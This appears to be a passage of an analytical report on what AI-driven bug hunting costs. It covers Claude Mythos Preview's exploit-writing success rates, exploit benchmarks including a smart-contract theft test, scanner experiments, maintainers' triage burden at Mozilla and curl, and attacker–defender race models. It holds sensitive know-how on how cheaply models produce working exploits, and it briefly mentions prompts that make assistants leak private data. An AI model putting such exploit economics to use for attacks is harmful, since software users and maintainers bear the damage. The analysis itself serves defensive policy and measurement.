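*Claude Mythos Preview*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for the model, reports that the model's successes used only four distinct bugs, and those of Opus 4.6 used one. If each trial could use only its own crash, and each crash had a different cause, four bugs would account for at most 20 successes. Many trials must therefore have used the same few flaws. The 72.4% is the chance that a trial reached an exploit by some route, not the share of flaws the model can exploit.

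Anthropic reran the test without the two easiest bugs. *Firefox 147*, from the same digest, reports an overall success rate of 85.2% for Mythos Preview in the rerun. This rate counts partial control as success, so it doesn't show how often the model still produced a complete exploit.

Flaws that already have a patch are another common starting point for attackers. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts worked. One of the two exploits the team describes in detail cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. If every attempt had cost $2,000, each success would have cost under $4,000 on average, including failures. The model sometimes referred to published instructions for exploiting these flaws, so exploiting a new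 flaw could cost more.

### Tests with a fixed budget

Anthropic gives every model the same search budget of one run on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Its success rate was about 8.5% if any crash counts, but about one in 700 runs if only complete control counts.

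*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports on two newer tests from university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. ExploitGym uses 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. In both, the model is told about the flaw and only has to write an exploit.

| Test | Budget for each flaw | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
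|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Six trials of up to 300 turns | 21 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Two hours | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 |

A turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. In half of the ExploitBench trials, the harness prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. These results date from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's reported perfect score on ExploitBench.

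Mythos Preview could have exploited 21 of the 41 flaws at least once with very different success rates. If it had an 11% chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would exploit about half of the flaws within six attempts at each, and each success would take nine attempts on average. If it always succeeded on half of the flaws and never on the rest, attempts spread evenly across the flaws would yield a success every two attempts on average, but more attempts on the other half would never succeed. Telling these cases apart requires the success rate for each flaw, not just the number of flaws exploited at least once.

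Giving each model the same number of turns or hours doesn't make spending equal. A time limit favours a fast model, and 300 turns cost more with an expensive one. ExploitBench's leaderboard also lists how much each model's runs cost, so readers can compare models on cost.

ExploitGym requires the model to use the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview did so on 157 tasks and broke in by other routes on another 69, for a total of 226. The lower count is more useful to a tester who wants to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which route worked.

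### Finding a flaw after someone points to it

Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets a stranger take over a machine that shares files through a service called NFS. The code copies data from the network into a 128-byte block of memory without checking that it fits. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether cheaper models could detect the flaw too. Fort founded AISLE, whose AI system finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself.

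Fort gave eight small or cheap models just the vulnerable function, told them that its input came from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. But only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of errors in the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that this is like distinguishing a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is searching the haystack. Unaided discovery requires several things to go right:

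$$\Pr(\text{discovery}) = \Pr(\text{look at the right code}) \times \Pr(\text{see the flaw}) \times \Pr(\text{keep the report})$$

Each factor after the first applies only if the earlier steps succeeded. Fort's test set the first factor to 1 and measured the second. He therefore calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he argues that a good harness also narrows the search before the model looks for flaws, as Anthropic's did by ranking files.

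Every function in the test also had a flaw, so a model could be right by always reporting one. Fort later gave six of the models both the flawed function and the repaired version, three times each. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than a repaired function that looks almost identical to the flawed one. But if a model did raise false alarms at that rate on 1,000 functions, only one of them flawed, it would report 667 problems, 666 of them false.

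### A cheap search of a whole system

AISLE's next experiment dealt more directly with the problem of searching a whole codebase for flaws. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model first writes a briefing on where untrusted data enters the file, then looks for flaws, then reviews each suspected flaw several times. During these reviews, it can search the rest of the code.

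Fort ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. His team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked, with help from coding assistants, and found several real, unfixed bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old, when Fort published. The scans of FreeBSD and OpenBSD and all the comparison tests cost less than $100 in model fees.

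This is real discovery, and it supports Fort's argument that a cheap model can make up for lower ability by looking everywhere. By the c/p formula, a model that costs a hundredth as much per attempt as another also costs less per success if its success rate is more than a hundredth of the other's. But a low price doesn't help with flaws the model can't recognise at all. When Fort tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful.

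Fort also claims that his scanner found "essentially the same core issue" as Mythos Preview in FreeBSD at less than a hundredth of the cost. This overstates his scanner's advantage. He appears to be using the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, which was in the tens of thousands of dollars. His models' success rates on the FreeBSD flaw come from scans of the file already known to contain it, and Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit. His $100 doesn't include the time people spent on the 30 to 40 candidates.

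In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar then ran the scanner on more of the code, about 50 FreeBSD files including the vulnerable one. The runs used two models small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and neither reported the flaw. Gemma 4 31B described a length check that wasn't in the code. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, detected the flaw but dropped it because it was rated valid in only one of three reviews.

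Repeating the scans and reviews showed that one run had given a badly misleading estimate of p. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the vulnerable file, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeated reviews.

But clearbluejar knew which file to scan again. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have to repeat the search on all 50 files and read all the resulting reports. Gemma's first run produced 30 reports, and only one described a real defect, which wasn't the flaw in question. An extra step that asked the model whether an attacker could reach each problem cut the 30 reports to five. clearbluejar also gave this filter a report of the real FreeBSD flaw five times, and the filter kept it each time. All the model use, including failed attempts, cost about $12.

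Gross reports another low cost, about $3 per run to rediscover a known flaw in the Linux kernel with a tool that selects the relevant code for the model. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, this covers only a search in the right place, whereas discovering a new flaw also means paying for all the runs that search in the wrong places.

### Which part of an attack gets cheaper?

Cheaper bug finding helps attackers most if finding bugs was what held them back. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes rating models by how much they reduce the cost of each stage of an attack. The paper compares this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Its basket contains typical attacks, such as phishing, ransomware and flooding a website with traffic.

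To build the basket, the team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and condensed them into seven typical attack patterns. They then used records of past intrusions and experts' estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. For each bottleneck, they test how quickly and reliably a model completes the task, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They use the results to calculate a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the model could reduce the time, effort or skill an attack takes.

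Suppose an attack costs $100,000: $50,000 to find a flaw, $30,000 to write an exploit, $19,000 to move through the victim's network and $1,000 to write phishing emails. A model that writes the emails for free saves the attacker 1%, while one that cuts the cost of finding a flaw by 90% saves 45%. Even if finding and exploiting flaws became free, the attack would still cost $20,000.

This approach links a test result to something attackers care about and shows defenders which stages need more protection. But the stage costs are hard to estimate, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that these costs are subjective and depend on context. A fixed basket can also become outdated, as it does in inflation statistics when people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. If new flaws become cheap to find, attackers may switch to kinds of attack that were too expensive to appear in the old records,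 so the team plans to keep updating the basket.

In their own trial, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and attack more targets. Models have improved so much since then that the result is out of date, but the method still applies. They also found that tests concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect stages such as reconnaissance and evading detection, where models show considerable potential.

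### What is a success worth?

Cost per success counts a trivial flaw the same as a disastrous one unless the tester sets a minimum standard for success. BountyBench, one of the three tests in the European Commission comparison, instead gives its tasks dollar values based on the rewards paid for reporting real flaws. Solving one $10,000 task therefore counts ten times as much as solving ten $100 tasks. Dividing the total value of the solved tasks by the cost of running the model would show whether a bounty hunter could make a profit with it.

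A bounty is only a rough measure of a flaw's danger, though. Pesoli and colleagues note that it usually pays for responsible disclosure and enough evidence for the software's maker to act. The amount also depends on the payer's budget, so a serious flaw in a volunteer project may earn nothing even when a rich company would pay thousands for a modest one.

SCONE-bench, a test that Anthropic developed with outside partners, scores AI models by how much money an attacker could steal. Its targets are smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues gave models 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026 and let them attack each one eight times in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Most of that gap arose because no other model exploited every contract, so the total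 depends heavily on which contracts the test includes.

The whole test took 96 attempts, eight per contract, and would have cost less than $100,000 even at $1,000 per attempt. But a real thief would also have to search many contracts that have no usable flaw or hold little money, and might not be able to sell the stolen currency at the price used in the test.

In 2024, one broker reportedly offered up to $3 million for an exploit against Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for one against the iPhone, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Such prices are for exclusive, reliable exploits that work against fully protected devices. The $2,000 Firefox exploits worked only with protections removed, so their cost is a poor guide to the cost of producing an exploit ready for real attacks.

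## What does checking and fixing the findings cost, and who pays?

The cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD search left out the work of checking the findings and repairing the code. Pesoli and colleagues account for that work by splitting the cost of a bug-hunting campaign into five parts:

| Stage | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, $C_G$ | Running the model and its tools to produce candidates | Model fees plus tools |
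| Validation, $C_V$ | Reproducing each candidate and removing false ones and duplicates | $N_c \times h_v \times w_v$ |
| Impact assessment, $C_I$ | Establishing whether an attacker could exploit a real flaw, and to what effect | $N_s \times h_i \times w_i$ |
| Remediation packaging, $C_R$ | Preparing a patch, tests and an explanation for the maintainers | $N_s \times h_r \times w_r$ |
| Triage, $C_T$ | Setting priorities, handling disclosure, reviewing the patch and shipping it | $N_s \times h_t \times w_t$ |

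Here $N_c$ is the number of candidates and $N_s$ is the number that prove to be real vulnerabilities. Each $h$ is the number of hours one item takes at a given stage, and each $w$ is the hourly cost of the person doing the work. Every candidate goes through validation, but only real vulnerabilities go through the three later stages.

If $\pi_s$ is the share of candidates that are real vulnerabilities (so $N_s = N_c\,\pi_s$), and $\pi_e$ is the share of those that an attacker could exploit in the situation the team cares about, then

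$$\text{Cost per validated finding} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_c\,\pi_s}$$

$$\text{Cost per exploitable finding} = \frac{C_G + C_V + C_I}{N_c\,\pi_s\,\pi_e}$$

$$\text{Cost per accepted fix} = \frac{C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T}{N_c\,\pi_s}$$

Substituting the stage costs into the last formula shows which of them depend on precision:

$$\text{Cost per accepted fix} = \frac{C_G/N_c + h_v w_v}{\pi_s} + h_r w_r + h_t w_t$$

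Suppose a candidate finding costs $50 to generate and takes an hour to check, and one candidate in five is real. Each real flaw then takes four hours to package and four to triage. At $150 an hour, an accepted fix costs $2,200. Making the model free would reduce that to $1,950, while doubling the precision to two in five would reduce it to $1,700.

The formula assumes that maintainers fix every real flaw. If they fixed only half, the cost of finding and checking per fix would double. The formula also doesn't specify who pays for the checking. A company pays for it if it checks its candidates before sending them to the maintainers, who otherwise have to do that work themselves.

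### What happened to the other 90 Firefox reports?

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox during a two-week search in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in all, so Mozilla had to go through about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one.

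Neither company has published how long this took. Pesoli and colleagues put assumed hours and wages into their model:

| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to check one report | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cost of an expert's hour | $100 | $250 |
| Checking all 112 reports | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Per accepted vulnerability | $255 | $2,545 |
| Per high-severity vulnerability | $400 | $4,000 |

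They also assume that running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, so checking could easily cost as much as the search. They offer these numbers as a sensitivity check, not an estimate of what Mozilla spent. The actual hours may have been near the low end, because the reports came with minimal test cases, short inputs that trigger the bug. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the test cases let its security team reproduce each issue quickly, and engineers began fixing bugs within hours.

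Twenty-two of the 112 reports (19.6%) were vulnerabilities. Mozilla describes the rest as "90 other bugs", most of which it had already fixed, so by its account the remaining 80% were not false alarms. Some were assertion failures, in which a program stops because a check on one of its own assumptions fails. Others were logic errors of kinds that fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs) had not found before. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) also describes them as non-security issues.

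Anthropic sent Mozilla unvalidated crash reports because Mozilla asked for them. Three Anthropic researchers had validated the first bug before reporting it, and by the time they submitted it, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without validating each crash, even though some might have no security implications.

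The 19.6% is therefore the share of reports that mattered for security. The share that described a real bug was much higher, perhaps close to 100%, since Anthropic expected later releases to fix whatever Firefox 148 had not. If it was close to 100%, checking would cost $50 to $500 per real bug on the same assumed hours and wages. The gap between the 19.6% and the 90.8% from Anthropic's open-source campaign also doesn't show that the newer model was four or five times as precise, because outside firms in that campaign judged candidates that the model had put forward as vulnerabilities, whereas Mozilla had agreed to take any crash.

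For the security team's workload, though, 19.6% is still the right number, because somebody had to look at all 112 reports to find the 22 that needed urgent attention.

### Mozilla's own pipeline

Mozilla then took over the searching. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false positives to be worth expanding. The new harness, which Mozilla built on top of its fuzzing system, has the model write and run a test case for each suspected bug. Engineers never see suspected bugs that the model can't reproduce. Many copies run in parallel, each on one file. The pipeline then compares their findings with known bugs and passes the new ones to the people who triage, patch and release.

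Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outside reporters submitted only 41 of the 423.

Of the 112 earlier reports, 22 (19.6%) were security bugs. All 271 of the later ones were, but those are what remained after filtering, and Mozilla hasn't published how many candidates its pipeline discarded, so the figures don't show how much precision changed. CVE counts would be even more misleading. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs for the first campaign, but it groups bugs that it finds internally, so three CVEs cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271.

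Mozilla avoids most of the work of impact assessment because it generally doesn't build exploits to see whether an attacker could use a bug. If a crash shows a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, rates it high and fixes it. Some of the bugs it fixes this way could never have been exploited. But fixing a bug often takes less work than arguing about whether it is exploitable, and under this policy Mozilla can't wrongly dismiss a memory error as harmless.

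Fixing the bugs still took a lot of effort. More than 100 people contributed code, and others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla hasn't published their hours. If 100 people had each spent one 40-hour week on the work, at the wages Pesoli and colleagues assume, it would have cost between $400,000 and $1 million, or roughly $1,500 to $3,700 for each of the 271 bugs. Most open-source projects can't absorb that. Mozilla has enough staff to do so, though it meant what Mozilla calls long days.

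### curl's better reports and longer queue

Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, has described in unusual detail how incoming reports affect a small project. He and his security team needed "a number of hours" to check even the five findings from Mythos Preview's first scan, according to his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

For years, more than 15% of the reports curl received described real vulnerabilities. The rate fell below 5% in 2025, when people began submitting flaws made up by language models, according to daniel.haxx.se. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described ordinary bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). At the end of the month, curl closed its bug bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities since 2019.

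The share of curl's reports that were real vulnerabilities then at least tripled, but the maintainers' workload also grew. By April, the share was back up to 15–16%, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* adds that another 30% or so were ordinary bugs, and that reports now came once a day, compared with once every 50 hours in 2025. These rates imply that curl went from at most one confirmed vulnerability every six weeks to about one a week. Its maintainers had twice as many reports to read and at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

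Each confirmed vulnerability needs a patch, but Stenberg also has to find out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss it all with the reporter and the rest of the team. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that this work takes hours to days per issue. He finds that better reports take longer to process, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Pesoli and colleagues' assumption of half an hour to two hours per report therefore looks low for curl, though it covers only validation.

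The rate of new reports dropped in late summer and then jumped. In late October curl received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at half an hour to two hours each, checking them takes five to 20 hours a day.

Severity scores would reflect almost none of this. As of May 2026, every vulnerability found in curl over the previous few years had been rated low or medium, and the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. The curl team still can't ignore such reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that most of them are accurate, and that leaving a real flaw in place because an AI found it would betray curl's users. Some team members also sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases.

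curl has tried several ways to cope. It refused all vulnerability reports during July and postponed a release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up, as daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced. Afterwards Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, in daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). Reports were still infrequent in mid-August, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, but the October surge suggests that the break gave the maintainers a rest without changing how much work would come later.

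Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that the flood of reports was the only reason for the change, and that more than 90% of recent submissions could quickly be recognised as below high severity. Anyone can help with a public report, whereas a private one can go only to a small, trusted team with rare skills. The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before the fix comes out.

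Secrecy may be less useful than it used to be. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load-balancing software HAProxy, argues that embargoes no longer make sense for flaws that widely available tools can find, because someone else may publish the same flaw the next day. The maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js report a load similar to curl's.

### Who pays?

No company owns curl. Support customers fund Stenberg's full-time work on it, and several of his teammates give up evenings and weekends. Users are also affected, though less visibly, because changes to curl are delayed. In June, security reports took up so much of Stenberg's time that he apologised for not merging more of the changes waiting for review, according to daniel.haxx.se's *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (2026).

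Pesoli and colleagues want companies that search the open-source software they depend on to pay for finding flaws, validating them and packaging fixes before contacting a project, so that maintainers only have to do triage. They would judge a search by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. By that measure, a tool that sends 50 checked flaws with good patches can score higher than one that sends 500 unchecked candidates, even if the 500 contain more real flaws.

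Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects covers part of the cost. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that after curl enrolled, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November. The scanner had rated one medium and 44 low, and it also listed 23 ordinary bugs. The reports came with reproducers, and many included a suggested patch, so Anthropic had paid for the search and much of the work of preparing the reports. But even at one hour each, deciding whether the 45 were real would take one person more than a working week.

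Bounties can also shift costs, since the payer chooses what to reward. Pesoli and colleagues report that Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. In April 2026, it changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the kinds of report it finds most valuable. They expect programmes to pay less for suspected vulnerabilities and more for reports that include a reproducer, an analysis of affected versions, a patch and tests.

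curl's experience doesn't settle whether removing the money improves quality. The false reports largely disappeared after the bounty ended, but models were improving at the same time, and Stenberg mainly credits the better tools because many other projects saw the same change. On the other hand, HackerOne's figures for the year before the closure show that reports to other bounty-paying projects, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. So a bounty alone doesn't explain the flood of bad reports either.

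### Does AI reduce the work it creates?

In July 2026 the CVE Program, which runs the catalogue of publicly known software flaws, held an online forum on AI-enabled discovery. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), a live poll showed strong agreement that AI had increased participants' workloads. Some said they were getting at least ten times as many reports, and many named triage as the main bottleneck.

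Researchers who look for flaws were generally positive about automation, but open-source maintainers tended to say that it had done little to reduce their manual work. A minority of respondents had noticed no meaningful change. People who are struggling are more likely to attend such a forum, and the organisers called the poll a beta test, so the poll is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

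AI-written patches already save some organisations time. At the forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them all. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom warned that a model can find a real vulnerability and still recommend a weak fix. Anthropic recommends checking automatically that the original bug no longer triggers and that the program still passes its other tests, but doesn't claim that a patch that passes both checks is ready to merge.

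A small project may gain less from a free patch than a bank does. If curl's maintainers spend most of their time deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability, and the repair is quick, the patch saves them only the smaller part of the work. It can even add work. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at once, partly because people were submitting AI-written code with long explanations that they didn't seem to understand.

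Automated triage would address the larger burden, but its mistakes matter more. Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 150 describe real vulnerabilities, and a filter correctly rejects 80% of the others but also rejects 10% of the real ones. The maintainers then have 305 reports to read instead of 1,000, but the filter has discarded 15 real vulnerabilities, and they won't know which ones unless they read the rejected reports.

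Some checks carry less of this risk. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, is developing a tool called MINT that first checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist in the project, which catches invented flaws with almost no effort. MINT also assesses the report against the project's security policy and writes a summary, but leaves the decision to a person. Leaving it to a person is sensible because models are worst at judging whether a bug matters in context. Stenberg considers them great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

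*AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recommends that auditors first study the code themselves and use AI late, to look for what they missed. Otherwise they spend their time sorting a tool's output before they understand the system. The paper comes from SRLabs, which sells security audits and so has a commercial interest in the value of human experts. SRLabs also points to a burden that is easy to overlook, the work developers do to stop automated warnings. Developers of OpenSC, a library for smart cards, discussed replacing a text-handling function partly because it kept attracting such warnings. One observer took this as a change to stop the reports, whether or not the code became safer.

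### Why checking is cheaper for an attacker

An attacker needs only one working exploit to break in and can confirm that it works by running it, but a defender has to check every reported finding and fix the real ones.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are real vulnerabilities and 20 are exploitable. An attacker spends $50 per candidate to have a model write an exploit and run it against a copy of the target. If the attempt always succeeds on an exploitable flaw, the attacker will need about 48 attempts on average to get one working exploit, at a cost of about $2,400. A defender who spends an hour checking each candidate, at $150 an hour, pays $150,000 and then has 200 flaws to repair.

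The defender can, and probably should, run the same exploit-writing model to pick out the 20 worst flaws cheaply. But this wouldn't rule out the other 980, because a failed exploit doesn't prove that code is safe. An attacker who discards an exploitable candidate loses very little, while a defender who makes the same mistake leaves the code open to attack.

Test cases make some kinds of bug easier to check. A crash is easy to reproduce automatically, which is why Mozilla's harness can filter memory errors so well. But a flaw in a program's logic, such as one that lets a customer delete somebody else's jobs, may not crash anything. To recognise it, a reviewer has to know what the program was supposed to forbid.

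The example also makes the attacker's task look easier than it often is. According to Mozilla, a single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, so an attacker normally has to chain several to escape the sandbox. An exploit that works on a copy of the target may also fail on the real one or set off an alarm there.

Defenders can sometimes avoid having to check and fix individual findings by removing a whole class of flaws. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, shared objects that the browser's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one by one and made the prototypes unchangeable by default. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw that the model had tried this route many times and failed. Those attempts left Mozilla with nothing to triage and showed that the earlier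 change was working.

### What should developers publish?

Pesoli and colleagues propose 16 items that every AI bug-hunting campaign should report. Five describe volume: raw candidates, candidates left after removing duplicates, reports submitted, findings accepted, and the number of reports reviewed for each accepted finding. Four cover severity, exploitability, the supporting evidence, and whether a patch and tests exist. Three record the hours spent on validation, impact assessment and maintainers' review. The last four describe the search: the time to the first useful finding, the number of runs and the cost of failed ones, the engineering work on the harness, and the total cost of computing and tools.

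Developers publish some of these, but rarely the ones that would give a cost per fix:

| | Anthropic's first Firefox search | Anthropic's OpenBSD search | Mozilla's Firefox 150 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates before filtering | No | No | No |
| Reports or findings | 112 | "Several dozen" | 271 |
| Accepted vulnerabilities | 22 | No | 271 |
| Severity | 14 high | Selected examples only | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low |
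| Time to first useful finding | 20 minutes | No | No |
| Number of runs | No | About 1,000 | No |
| Cost of the search | No | Under $20,000 | No |
| Hours of human work | No | No | No |

There is a count of accepted vulnerabilities for the Firefox search and a price for the OpenBSD search, but neither search has both. Anthropic's dashboard for its open-source campaign gives more of the volume figures, including the numbers of candidates, outside reviews and fixes. curl's policy is to publish every report it receives once the team has dealt with it, including the invalid ones, so outsiders can calculate the precision of those reports.

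Pesoli and colleagues also warn that the published campaigns are probably not typical. Well-funded organisations like to announce successes, and a team that overwhelmed a project with false reports has little reason to write about it. A standard list of fields would help only if developers also filled it in for campaigns that went badly.

The most important missing figure is the hours of human work, because nobody can calculate accepted fixes per maintainer-hour without it. A project could collect it without adding much to the burden by timing its work on a random sample of one report in ten, from when someone opens the report to when the team rejects it or ships a fix.

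## Does cheaper bug finding favour attackers or defenders?

The longer a flaw takes to check and fix, the more time attackers have to find the same flaw, perhaps with the same AI model, and exploit it before users install the fix. Three mathematical models from 2026 offer ways to work out who gains when searching gets cheaper for everyone.

### A race to the same flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat discovery as a race. The attacker chooses an amount of effort, a, and each unit of effort finds the flaw at a rate r, so the attacker's overall rate is ra. The defender finds it at a rate m. If both rates stay constant, then

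$$\Pr(\text{attacker is first}) = \frac{ra}{ra + m}$$

Suppose an attacker would need 100 days on average to find a certain flaw and the defender would need 50. Their daily rates of discovery are 0.01 and 0.02, so the attacker finds the flaw first one time in three. If a new AI model makes both sides ten times faster, the rates become 0.1 and 0.2, and the attacker still finds it first one time in three.

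In this race, a defender who finds the flaw first removes it at once. Owners of ordinary software can't do that. If a fix takes another D days to reach users, the defender has to find the flaw first and the attacker then has to miss it for D more days. Adding that delay to the race gives

$$\Pr(\text{attacker finds it before the fix}) = 1 - \frac{m}{ra+m}\,e^{-raD}$$

With a delay of 30 days, the two cases no longer look alike:

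| | Before | Both sides ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker is first | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that the attacker finds the flaw before the fix arrives | 51% | 97% |
| Average time the attacker can use the flaw | 29 days | 25 days |

A 30-day delay helps the attacker more when finding the flaw takes ten days instead of 100. If the delay also shrank tenfold, to three days, the chance would go back to 51%. Real delays are often longer than 30 days. In Verizon's survey, the median was 43 days even for flaws that CISA lists as under attack. The formula also doesn't account for the published patch, which can show attackers where to look.

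The last row of the table is slightly better for defenders. The attacker nearly always finds the flaw in time, but the defender also starts on the fix sooner, so the attacker has a little less time to use it. That helps if the damage grows by the day, as when a spy reads a company's email, but not if the intruder needs only an hour to copy a database.

### Can defenders make searching unprofitable?

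So far the attacker's effort has been fixed. Majumdar and Chavan let the attacker choose it, in what economists call a Stackelberg game: the defender commits to a level of defence, and the attacker sees it and responds. The attacker pays c for each unit of effort and gains v for each unit of time that the exploit keeps working. Once there has been a break-in, the defender ends it at a rate μ, so it lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

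$$\frac{v}{\mu} \times \frac{ra}{ra+m} - ca$$

Effort has diminishing returns, because the chance of winning can't exceed 1. The first small amount of effort is the most productive, and it earns vr/(mμ) per unit. If that doesn't cover the cost, no larger amount will, so the attacker gives up when

$$m\mu \geq \frac{vr}{c}$$

In the paper's illustrative example, v is 4 and all the other quantities are 1. The product on the left is 1 and the threshold is 4, so the attacker searches, and wins half the time. The same formulas show what happens as different things speed up:

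| What becomes ten times faster | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The attacker's search | 84% |
| Both sides' searches | 50% |
| Both sides' searches, and the ending of break-ins | 0%: attacking no longer pays |

Majumdar and Chavan also calculate how a defender should spend its money. When they cut the cost of attacking to an eighth, the best plan added nothing to discovery and made repair 2.4 times as fast, even though they had priced repair at twice as much as discovery. The expected break-in time was 0.30, compared with 0.79 for a defender who could buy only more discovery, and the total cost, including losses, was 4.10 instead of 6.57. But if deterring every attack would cost more than the attacks do, the defender is better off accepting some of them.

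These results depend on the strong assumptions that the attacker knows how good the defence is, pays for all the effort in advance, and earns money steadily for as long as the break-in lasts. But outsiders can rarely tell how much a company spends on testing. A ransomware gang that gets one large payment would care less about a quick repair. A government that wants one particular target's secrets may value them so highly that no realistic defence would deter it.

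The model also covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that make an assistant leak private data. The company that runs the assistant can often change a filter for every user at once, so instant repair is less unrealistic there than for software on other people's machines.

### When attackers attract more attackers

A published flaw seldom has only one attacker, because exploit code circulates and each success draws in others. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a branching process, which is also used to describe how infections spread. In the model, each active attacker attracts new ones at a certain rate, uses the flaw once and then leaves. If attackers arrive faster than they leave, their number grows exponentially.

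Meanwhile, the defender has to find each flaw and then patch it, and flaws wait in a queue to be patched. Suppose programmers create 0.8 flaws a week and the team can patch one a week on average. The average flaw then spends five weeks in the queue, including the week it takes to patch. This is 1 divided by the team's spare capacity of 0.2 flaws a week (1 − 0.8).

Cosandal and colleagues show that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

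$$\text{attacker growth} < \min(\text{discovery rate},\ \text{patching rate} - \text{rate of new flaws})$$

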